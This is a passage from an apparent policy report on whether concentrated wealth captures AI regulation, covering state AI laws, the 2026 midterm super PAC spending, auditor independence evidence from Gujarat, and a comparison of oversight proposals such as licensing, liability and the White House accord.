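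Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, the form of capture usually associated with Stigler. One of them said that AI developers were not yet trying to keep rivals out because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds now that Anthropic has $17 billion in quarterly revenue, so the worry may deserve more attention than it got in 2024.

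The interviews are also out of date on donations. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but they were interviewed before AI companies' political committees began spending millions of dollars on single primaries. One interviewee mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI, but nobody could say how well such campaigns worked. Judging by Pew's figures, they have not made Americans less concerned about AI overall.

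Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured. But the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about whether innovation or preventing harm matters more will disagree about which laws count as captured. The sample was also small and not random, and showing the experts a list of channels may have prompted them to mention more. The counts therefore show which channels these experts found plausible but don't measure how much each one changed policy.

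Of the channels in the table, status comes closest to an effect of personal wealth, because a billionaire founder might impress an official more than any ordinary chief executive could. But the founder's technical reputation and fame may matter more than money.

### Where experts rank concentrated power

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks they considered most serious. The survey ran from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks, including "power centralization", which meant AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful systems.

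Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity over the next five years if organisations carry on as usual, averaging 3.47 on a five-point scale. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralisation, followed by disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%).

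Concentrated power and damaged public knowledge, the two sides of the common-cause claim, are therefore both among these experts' leading worries. But the experts rated the risks separately and did not estimate whether one causes the other. The definition of the concentrated-power risk also describes AI concentrating power, which is one of the feedback arrows in the causal diagram. A person could rank this risk first and still doubt that existing fortunes keep AI regulation weak.

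The 18% figure also calls for caution. "Catastrophic" covered events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated severity only in areas they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists may also be unusually worried about their own subject. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% took part. Saeri and colleagues also point to earlier research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

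They do suggest one way for safeguards to fail together. The experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for reducing the risks, but competition gives developers a reason to cut corners and to press governments for weaker rules. This mechanism depends on competition between companies and does not require concentrated wealth.

### Using surveys to test cause

An interviewee can report that a company tried to influence a bill, but seldom knows what the bill would have said without that influence. Similarly, a poll can measure distrust of AI companies without showing whether it came from the news, from using a chatbot or from losing work, and asking more people the same question does not fix this.

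Researchers could test part of the causal claim by surveying the same people before and after a change in media ownership. They might ask a city's residents whether federal law requires companies to test AI models before release, then repeat the question a year after a television group buys the city's stations. They could compare the answers with those from cities where the owners stay the same. A few questions on food safety would show whether any loss of knowledge was specific to AI.

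## Case histories of AI laws and elections, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels took up rules for advanced AI, and companies tried to block or reshape nearly all of them. In 2026 the fight moved into elections. The industry has had mixed results, so these cases can help show when its spending works.

### California's two bills

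In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They mostly argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models, and that such rules belonged in federal law. Elon Musk supported the bill. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support.

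Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Rogelberg reports that he thought it too broad and feared it would stifle innovation. But in his veto message, Newsom also complained that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is a reason for a broader law. Lobbying may have changed his mind, or he may have had honest doubts. California's budget also depends heavily on income tax from a small number of very rich people, many of them in technology. A governor might avoid upsetting them even if they never lobbied him, and in that case concentrated wealth would have affected the decision without leaving any record of spending. California's lobbying reports are little help because they list the bills a company worked on but not how much it spent on each.

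A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

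The opponents of SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year and weakened it, but they didn't prevent it. The public had some chance to follow the debate over that bill, which drew in Hollywood actors and famous computer scientists. SB 53 attracted far less attention and still passed, but it required much less than SB 1047 and a leading AI company supported it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, requiring companies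 to report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The companies failed to stop New York's law but got most of its penalties removed. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of result, in which a politician gives something to each side. A count of which bills passed would record New York as a defeat for the industry, even though someone who compared the drafts might call it a success.

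### Overriding the states

Many technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws with a single set of federal rules (preemption). They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). A weak federal law would also free them from stricter state laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the provision. Few voters had heard of it, but its opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Anthropic opposed it too. Stigler's finding about livestock farmers and vets fits this case better than a theory based on public attention, because the opponents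 were already organised and knew what they would lose.

In December 2025 President Trump tried another approach, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. But the order could discourage states from passing new laws.

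AI industry sources have given Trump $42 million in the 2026 election cycle, according to *Beneficiaries*, a Citation Needed tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's earlier spending on his administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The order is consistent with this, but Trump had campaigned in 2024 on repealing his predecessor's AI rules, so donors may have paid for something he already intended to do. They may also have paid to stay in favour with a president whose decisions affect their businesses in many other ways.

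The White House also pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", and in June he won his primary for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.) Defying the industry and a president from his own party did not end his career, but one primary is little evidence about legislators who gave in quietly.

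In November 2026, the AI industry's main super PAC network was still seeking a federal law to override state AI laws. The accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September is voluntary, so it doesn't override those laws.

### Rival bills in Illinois and a delay in Europe

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed different bills in 2026. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, reports that the bill OpenAI backed would protect developers from liability if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would be protected only if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill Anthropic backed, SB3261, would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and to report incidents that could kill or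 seriously injure 50 or more people.

Under these thresholds, if an AI system killed 60 people, the victims' families could sue the developer in the ordinary way, because OpenAI's shield starts at 100, but if it killed 600, a developer that had published its reports could be safe from lawsuits. A supporter could reply that disasters on that scale might bankrupt any company, and that governments should handle them, as they do nuclear accidents. But nuclear operators have to pay into an insurance scheme in return for limits on their liability.

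Both bills were still before the legislature in April 2026, so they are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they could get. They also cast doubt on Schneier and Sanders's claim that the two companies are fundamentally on the same side. Anthropic's bill would create duties for Anthropic as well as its rivals, while OpenAI's would mainly reduce the risk of being sued.

Companies had more success in the European Union. During the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, France and Germany, each home to a promising AI start-up, resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament insisted on them, and the Act kept a reduced version. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules. The European Commission refused, then proposed a shorter pause in November. In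 May 2026, Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in force.

The companies had a practical argument for the pause as well as political influence. The technical standards that explain how to comply with the Act were late, which made compliance difficult. But the pause also applied to companies that were ready. Few members of the public followed the dispute, and hardly any large business opposed the pause. The EU's lobbying register doesn't show how much companies spent lobbying on it.

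### The money behind the midterms

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

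The groups disagree less than they appear to in their adverts. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, both support some guardrails, including protections for children, and they disagree mainly about preemption.

Leading the Future is unusually good evidence about the role of personal wealth, because Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million, about two-thirds of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed traces from the AI industry to the group. Without a few people who could each give $25 million, the network would have been much smaller. Public First's backing is more corporate. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a non-profit affiliated with Public First. But Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending its gifts on elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1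 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, by Citation Needed's count. Larger totals measure donations rather than spending. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Citation Needed's total of $207 million also includes donations to candidates and parties.

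### One Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, where the Democratic primary in June effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future made him its main target, and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

Published totals for the race run from under $10 million to over $40 million, mostly because they cover different dates and different groups.

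| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $9.67 million | AI super PACs' spending up to June 4: $5.50 million for Bores, $4.17 million against |
| $17.6 million or more | Up to June 17: over $10 million from groups partly funded by Anthropic, $7.6 million from Leading the Future |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks only |
| About $23.1 million | The two main networks: about $15 million for, $8.1 million against |
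| $27.41 million | AI-linked super PACs in both camps: $19.26 million for, $8.15 million against |
| More than $40 million | Every outside group, whatever its subject |

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives the lowest figure, which dates from almost three weeks before the vote. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gives the next lowest. The final counts show almost the same spending against Bores, so nearly all the remaining difference is in the spending for him.

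The $27.41 million reported in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* includes about $4.3 million of support that Stan's count of the main networks leaves out. Other donors can account for most of that. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. The committee Dream NYC, which got $290,000 of its first $402,510 from one Anthropic employee, had spent $581,549 by June 4. The gap of about $1.8 million between Sledge's and Stan's counts of the two networks is harder to explain, but probably arises because they differ on which small committees belong to Public First.

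*The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the figure of more than $40 million. That total must include spending for other candidates, much of it the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, contributed in support of Lasher. The best single figure for spending on the AI industry's fight is therefore $27.4 million, with more than twice as much spent for Bores as against him.

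Bloomberg spent more helping Lasher, the winner, than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. The popular account of the race, in which two AI companies wasted their money and the voters ignored them, is therefore incomplete. Bloomberg's gift may not have been decisive, since Rogelberg notes that Lasher was already the favourite. But the result doesn't show that voters can resist great wealth, because a billionaire backed the winner.

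Leading the Future also gained little from Bores's defeat. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them.

Some people think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports conflicting polls from March. Public First's affiliate put him at 20% and Leading the Future put him at 11%, and each had a reason to publish its number. Bores did much better in the election, but by then his own supporters had spent $19 million. The attacks may have made him better known and also cost him votes. He lost by only about four points, and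 adverts may matter more than usual in a primary because voters can't choose by party.

### Winning safe seats and losing close ones

Leading the Future's record looked good until the autumn. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, according to the article from Lieu's office, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway. Donors can therefore get a high success rate by choosing likely winners.

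Results were worse in some contested primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions of dollars in Illinois in March and often lost. In Texas that month, an affiliate of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advert calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", and he won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advert never mentioned AI explicitly, only technology investment to "defeat China". Leading the Future's network presumably did not think its views on AI were popular.

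Such adverts also matter to the claim that concentrated wealth contributes to declining public knowledge. Viewers of the Gober advert learned nothing about AI policy, although AI policy was the reason for it. However, Axios reported that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue. Voters could hear more about AI money and still learn little about what either side wanted to do with AI.

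By autumn the networks had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expense in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

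Those losses don't show that AI money repels voters, because Democrats won control of Congress and Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their adverts. Republicans supported by the pro-safety network also lost, which points to the same explanation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that anger about data centres helped shape some important races, but the effects of a national swing and a local issue are hard to separate when both favour the same party.

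Citation Needed's *Elections* allows a rough check by listing 20 federal candidates who received money directly from AI companies or executives but had no super PAC support. Eleven won, seven lost, one chose not to run, and one race was still undecided. All eleven winners were running in seats that forecasters had rated "solid" or "likely" for their party. Of the seven losers, four lost primaries and the other three were running in toss-ups or in seats that leaned the other way. The forecasters' ratings, which did not specifically consider who received AI money, are enough to explain the November results. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat and $37,000 to the Republican, so either winner would have received AI money.

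The AI companies' clearest defeat came in local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of 41 of which went against the data centres. The rival companies all need data centres, so this was one of the few subjects on which their interests matched. A ballot measure also lets people vote on an issue without weighing it against a candidate's other policies. But towns are more likely to hold such votes when opposition is already strong, so these results don't represent American towns in general.

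People who dislike a data centre's noise or electricity use don't necessarily want stricter tests of AI models. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right that it isn't persuading voters, but that is not the only purpose of super PACs.

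Kovacevich argues that much of the spending was a message to politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to believe that anyone who wrote a strict AI law without the industry's agreement would face millions of dollars in attack adverts, while Public First wanted them to believe that someone would defend them. The cryptocurrency industry had used this method in 2024, when its super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars. In 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency rules, so legislators could side with the industry without losing many votes. Legislators who do the same on AI now risk being attacked for it, with nicknames such as "Data Center Darline".

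### Do safety laws protect the leading companies?

During the New York campaign, Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, said Bores's plans for AI regulation were "a dream come true" for technology companies because the plans would give those companies too much control (Fortune, 2026). Many investors and small developers similarly argue that AI safety laws in general favor large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over much more revenue.

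If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. It would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A company in Anthropic's position might gladly pay $5 million if the law removed a few competitors, and could describe its support as concern for safety.

Legislators anticipated this problem. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million, and SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The start-up in the example would pay nothing under SB 53. Most of the leading companies also opposed SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if it protected them from competition.

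The exemptions don't settle whether SB 53 protects incumbents. A future legislature could lower the thresholds, a company with revenue of $490 million might hesitate to grow, and large customers might expect small suppliers to follow the same rules as big ones. These are predictions, but they can be checked. If the law protects incumbents, developers should start to cluster just below its threshold, and fewer new ones should grow past it.

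The evidence better fits the charge that the leading companies got a mild law in place of a demanding one than the charge that they used the law to keep rivals out. SB 53 requires companies to publish the kind of safety plan that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing voluntarily, so those three had to change little. It also gives politicians a reason to say that they have dealt with the problem. New York then weakened its own bill to match.

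Whether that counts as capture depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was SB 1047, the companies gained a lot from the milder law. If it was no law, the public gained something, since companies can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty. The veto suggests that the stricter law couldn't have been enacted in California in 2024, though it might have been later, as public concern about AI grew.

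Donations to Bores also count against the theory that Anthropic supports safety laws to hurt its competitors. By early June, he had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, but also $73,800 from people at Google and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on him. The Google and OpenAI donors probably did not want to give Anthropic an advantage. They may not be typical of their colleagues, though, and the sums are tiny compared with what the super PACs spent.

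### Comparing the cases

Culpepper's theory predicts that business should do best on subjects the public isn't following. Rich interests should also do better when they agree with each other. The next table sorts the cases by public attention and by whether rich interests agreed. "High" attention means that voters decided the question directly or that it featured prominently in the campaigns. "Industry" means the companies and investors who wanted lighter rules or permission to build.

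| Case | Public attention | Rich interests | Did the industry get its way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Medium | Mostly united | Yes, the governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Low | Divided | No, but the law is mild |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Low | Divided | No, but the governor weakened it |
| Senate vote on preemption, 2025 | Medium | Divided | No, it lost 99–1 |
| Executive order on state laws, 2025 | Medium | Divided | Yes, though state laws remain |
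| EU delay, 2025–2026 | Low | Mostly united | Yes, for most high-risk duties |
| Illinois liability bills, 2026 | Low | Divided | Both still pending in April 2026 |
| Bores primary, 2026 | High | Divided | No, the winner wants similar rules |
| Close general-election races, 2026 | High | Divided | Mostly no |
| Data centre ballot measures, 2026 | High | Mostly united | No, in 40 of 41 |

Leaving out Illinois, the industry won three of nine cases, all among the six without high public attention. The two theories together fit the results slightly better. The industry won both of the cases in which rich interests were mostly united and public attention was not high, but only one of the other seven. When rich interests were united but public attention was high, as with data centres, they lost badly. This suggests that attention matters more than unity, but the only evidence is a single row of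 the table.

Chance could easily produce these patterns. If three wins were distributed at random among nine cases, the industry would win none of the three prominent ones about 24% of the time, and both of the quiet, united ones about 8% of the time. The 8% figure depends on how the cases are classified. It rises to 17% if Bores's loss, which Leading the Future wanted, counts as a win for the industry. If Musk and Anthropic's support for SB 1047 means that rich interests were divided over it, only the EU delay remains in the quiet, united group, and one case can't establish a pattern.

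The cases aren't independent, because the same few donors appear in most of them and the three prominent cases all took place in one election year that was bad for Republicans. Two of those three are elections of candidates, who may win or lose for reasons unrelated to AI, and the third concerns buildings that neighbours can see and hear. None of them tests what would happen if a technical rule about AI models became a major public issue.

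The executive order is the most important exception to the idea that money fails when wealthy interests are divided. Anthropic opposed preemption and the Senate had rejected it almost unanimously, but the president could sign the order alone. The industry would have needed a majority of senators to win the earlier vote. Concentrated wealth may be most effective where political power is also concentrated, but neither column of the table measures how concentrated political power is.

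The table also leaves out the least publicized decisions, where Culpepper would expect money to have the most influence. Journalists seldom write about a clause that a committee removed before anyone introduced the bill. The effect of the attacks on Bores could be hidden in the same way, because the politicians most frightened by them would not propose any AI bills. Researchers could look for this in 2027 by comparing the number and strictness of AI bills that legislators introduce in states where super PACs spent heavily and in similar states where they didn't.

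## Which forms of AI oversight still work under capture

If concentrated wealth weakens both regulators and public knowledge, a safeguard that needs a tough regulator or a watchful public will fail when people most need it. A robust proposal is one that still does most of its work when regulators are partly captured and the public is poorly informed. Five questions help to predict whether a proposal for AI is robust:

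- Who chooses the overseer, and who pays?
- How many independent bodies can act?
- How much does the rule leave to someone's discretion?
- Does it work only if the public is paying attention?
- How easily could someone weaken it later without anyone noticing?

These questions cover only how a measure performs after it is enacted. Some of the measures that would best resist capture are also the hardest to pass.

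### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a country has three safeguards against a dangerous AI system, and any one of them is enough to stop it. Each fails half the time. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Now suppose that one condition, such as the political power of AI companies' owners, affects all three. Half the time the condition is bad, and each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. The rest of the time, each has a 10% chance. Every safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all three fail is

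0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The risk has nearly tripled, although someone who checked each safeguard separately would see no difference.

Adding more safeguards with the same vulnerability reduces the risk only slowly. A fourth safeguard that fails half the time for unrelated reasons would cut the risk to about 18%. Getting below that with safeguards that share the vulnerability would take seven more.

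A shared cause can help when safeguards must work in sequence. For example, someone may have to reveal an accident before a lawyer can sue over it. In an illustration with invented numbers, where three steps must all succeed, a shared condition raises the chance of success from 12.5% to 36.5%, because good conditions also occur together. A shared cause is most dangerous when people count on one safeguard as a backup for another.

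### Evidence on how to design oversight

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an overseer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and normally hire that auditor themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. They randomly assigned auditors to those factories, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

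Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over, and their factories cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

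The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each mattered. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Repeat measurements could expose a dishonest auditor in Gujarat because there was a correct reading to compare with the auditor's.

Bond ratings also seem to depend on who pays for them. In the early 1970s Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did until 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging companies too and its ratings rose to match.

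The Gujarat team's next experiment suggests that officials should keep some discretion. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that when the regulator inspected randomly chosen factories about twice as often, the extra visits achieved little, because inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst polluters. The team estimated that inspections the regulator chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

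Insiders can get information past a captured regulator. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, while the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, exposed 7%. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare fraud prevented about ten times as much spending over five years as they recovered.

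Dyck and his co-authors found that 82% of employees who blew the whistle and gave their names lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily and give up on regulation too soon. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation does less good than it should but is still worth having. One remedy in the book is a paid advocate for the public, such as the Texas office that represents consumers when the state regulates insurance. Most of the book's evidence comes from case studies, which show that capture can be limited more clearly than they show which remedy works best.

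### Ten proposals

The table gives rough answers to the five questions for ten forms of AI oversight.

| Proposal | Who chooses and pays | Who can act | Discretion | Needs public attention | Easy to weaken quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Government | One agency | High | Partly | Yes, through budgets and appointments |
| Fixed ban | Government | Prosecutors | Low | To pass it | No, if the limit is in the law |
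| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | One auditor per company | High | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded assessors | The company | A few groups | High | Yes | Yes, when access expires |
| Competing private regulators | The company, from an approved list | Several, but each company picks one | High | Partly | Yes, by approving lax ones |
| Disclosure laws | No overseer at first | Anyone who reads the reports | Low | Yes | Yes, through vague reports |
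| Liability | Claimants and their lawyers | Anyone harmed | Medium | No | Partly, through user contracts |
| Whistleblower protection | Insiders choose to act | Any employee | Low | No | Partly |
| State laws beside federal ones | Each state | Up to 50 states | Varies | Varies | Not one by one |
| Company trust | The trust | One board | High | Partly | Yes, by amendment |

### Licences and bans

A licensing agency would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The great advantage is that the company has to prove its case before anyone gets hurt. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, began refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days if the agency raised no objection, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. Congress reversed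 the default in 1962, and an agency is harder to wear down when it can stop a product by doing nothing.

A licensing agency puts all the power to decide in one place. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the public hardly noticed the delegation. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape whatever rules lawmakers write for them, and so prefers to rely on general laws about harm, fraud and contracts. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that argument holds when capture is strong, but when capture is weak, a biased agency could still be better than none.

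The current US government doesn't want a licensing agency. Its proposed framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

A fixed ban leaves officials less to decide. If the law prohibits training runs above a certain amount of computing power, an inspector has to measure the computing power but not judge whether the model is safe. Legislators would have to vote in public to raise the limit.

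The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Someone would have to decide which systems had those traits, and the new department would be open to the same pressures as any other agency. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, officials would probably grant exceptions, which companies could lobby for.

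A numerical limit also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that some thresholds based on training missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of development. Ball would rather regulate whole companies, because they change less often than their models. But the greatest weakness of a ban is that captured legislators are unlikely to pass one.

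### Auditors that companies hire

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The accord sets out four layers of checks (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the results.

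The companies later agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
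| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies must hire them a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. A company could therefore choose and pay its auditor and write much of what it is audited against.

The accord that top tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, except that the law there required the audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee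 the effort.

Some auditors want stricter rules too. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help to design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would probably gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but their complaint fits the evidence from Gujarat.

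The accord did take effect quickly, and it covers all six companies, while state laws have taken years and Congress has passed nothing similar. It could also be a draft for something stronger. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Copying Gujarat would take only a few changes. The companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign auditors at random from a qualified list, and a second team could repeat part of each audit. But few firms can test advanced AI, so the list would be short, and most of the firms on it would already have worked for at least one of the companies.

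### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside the company and can follow a model through training and internal use, while an ordinary auditor may see only what the company hands over. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and in September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

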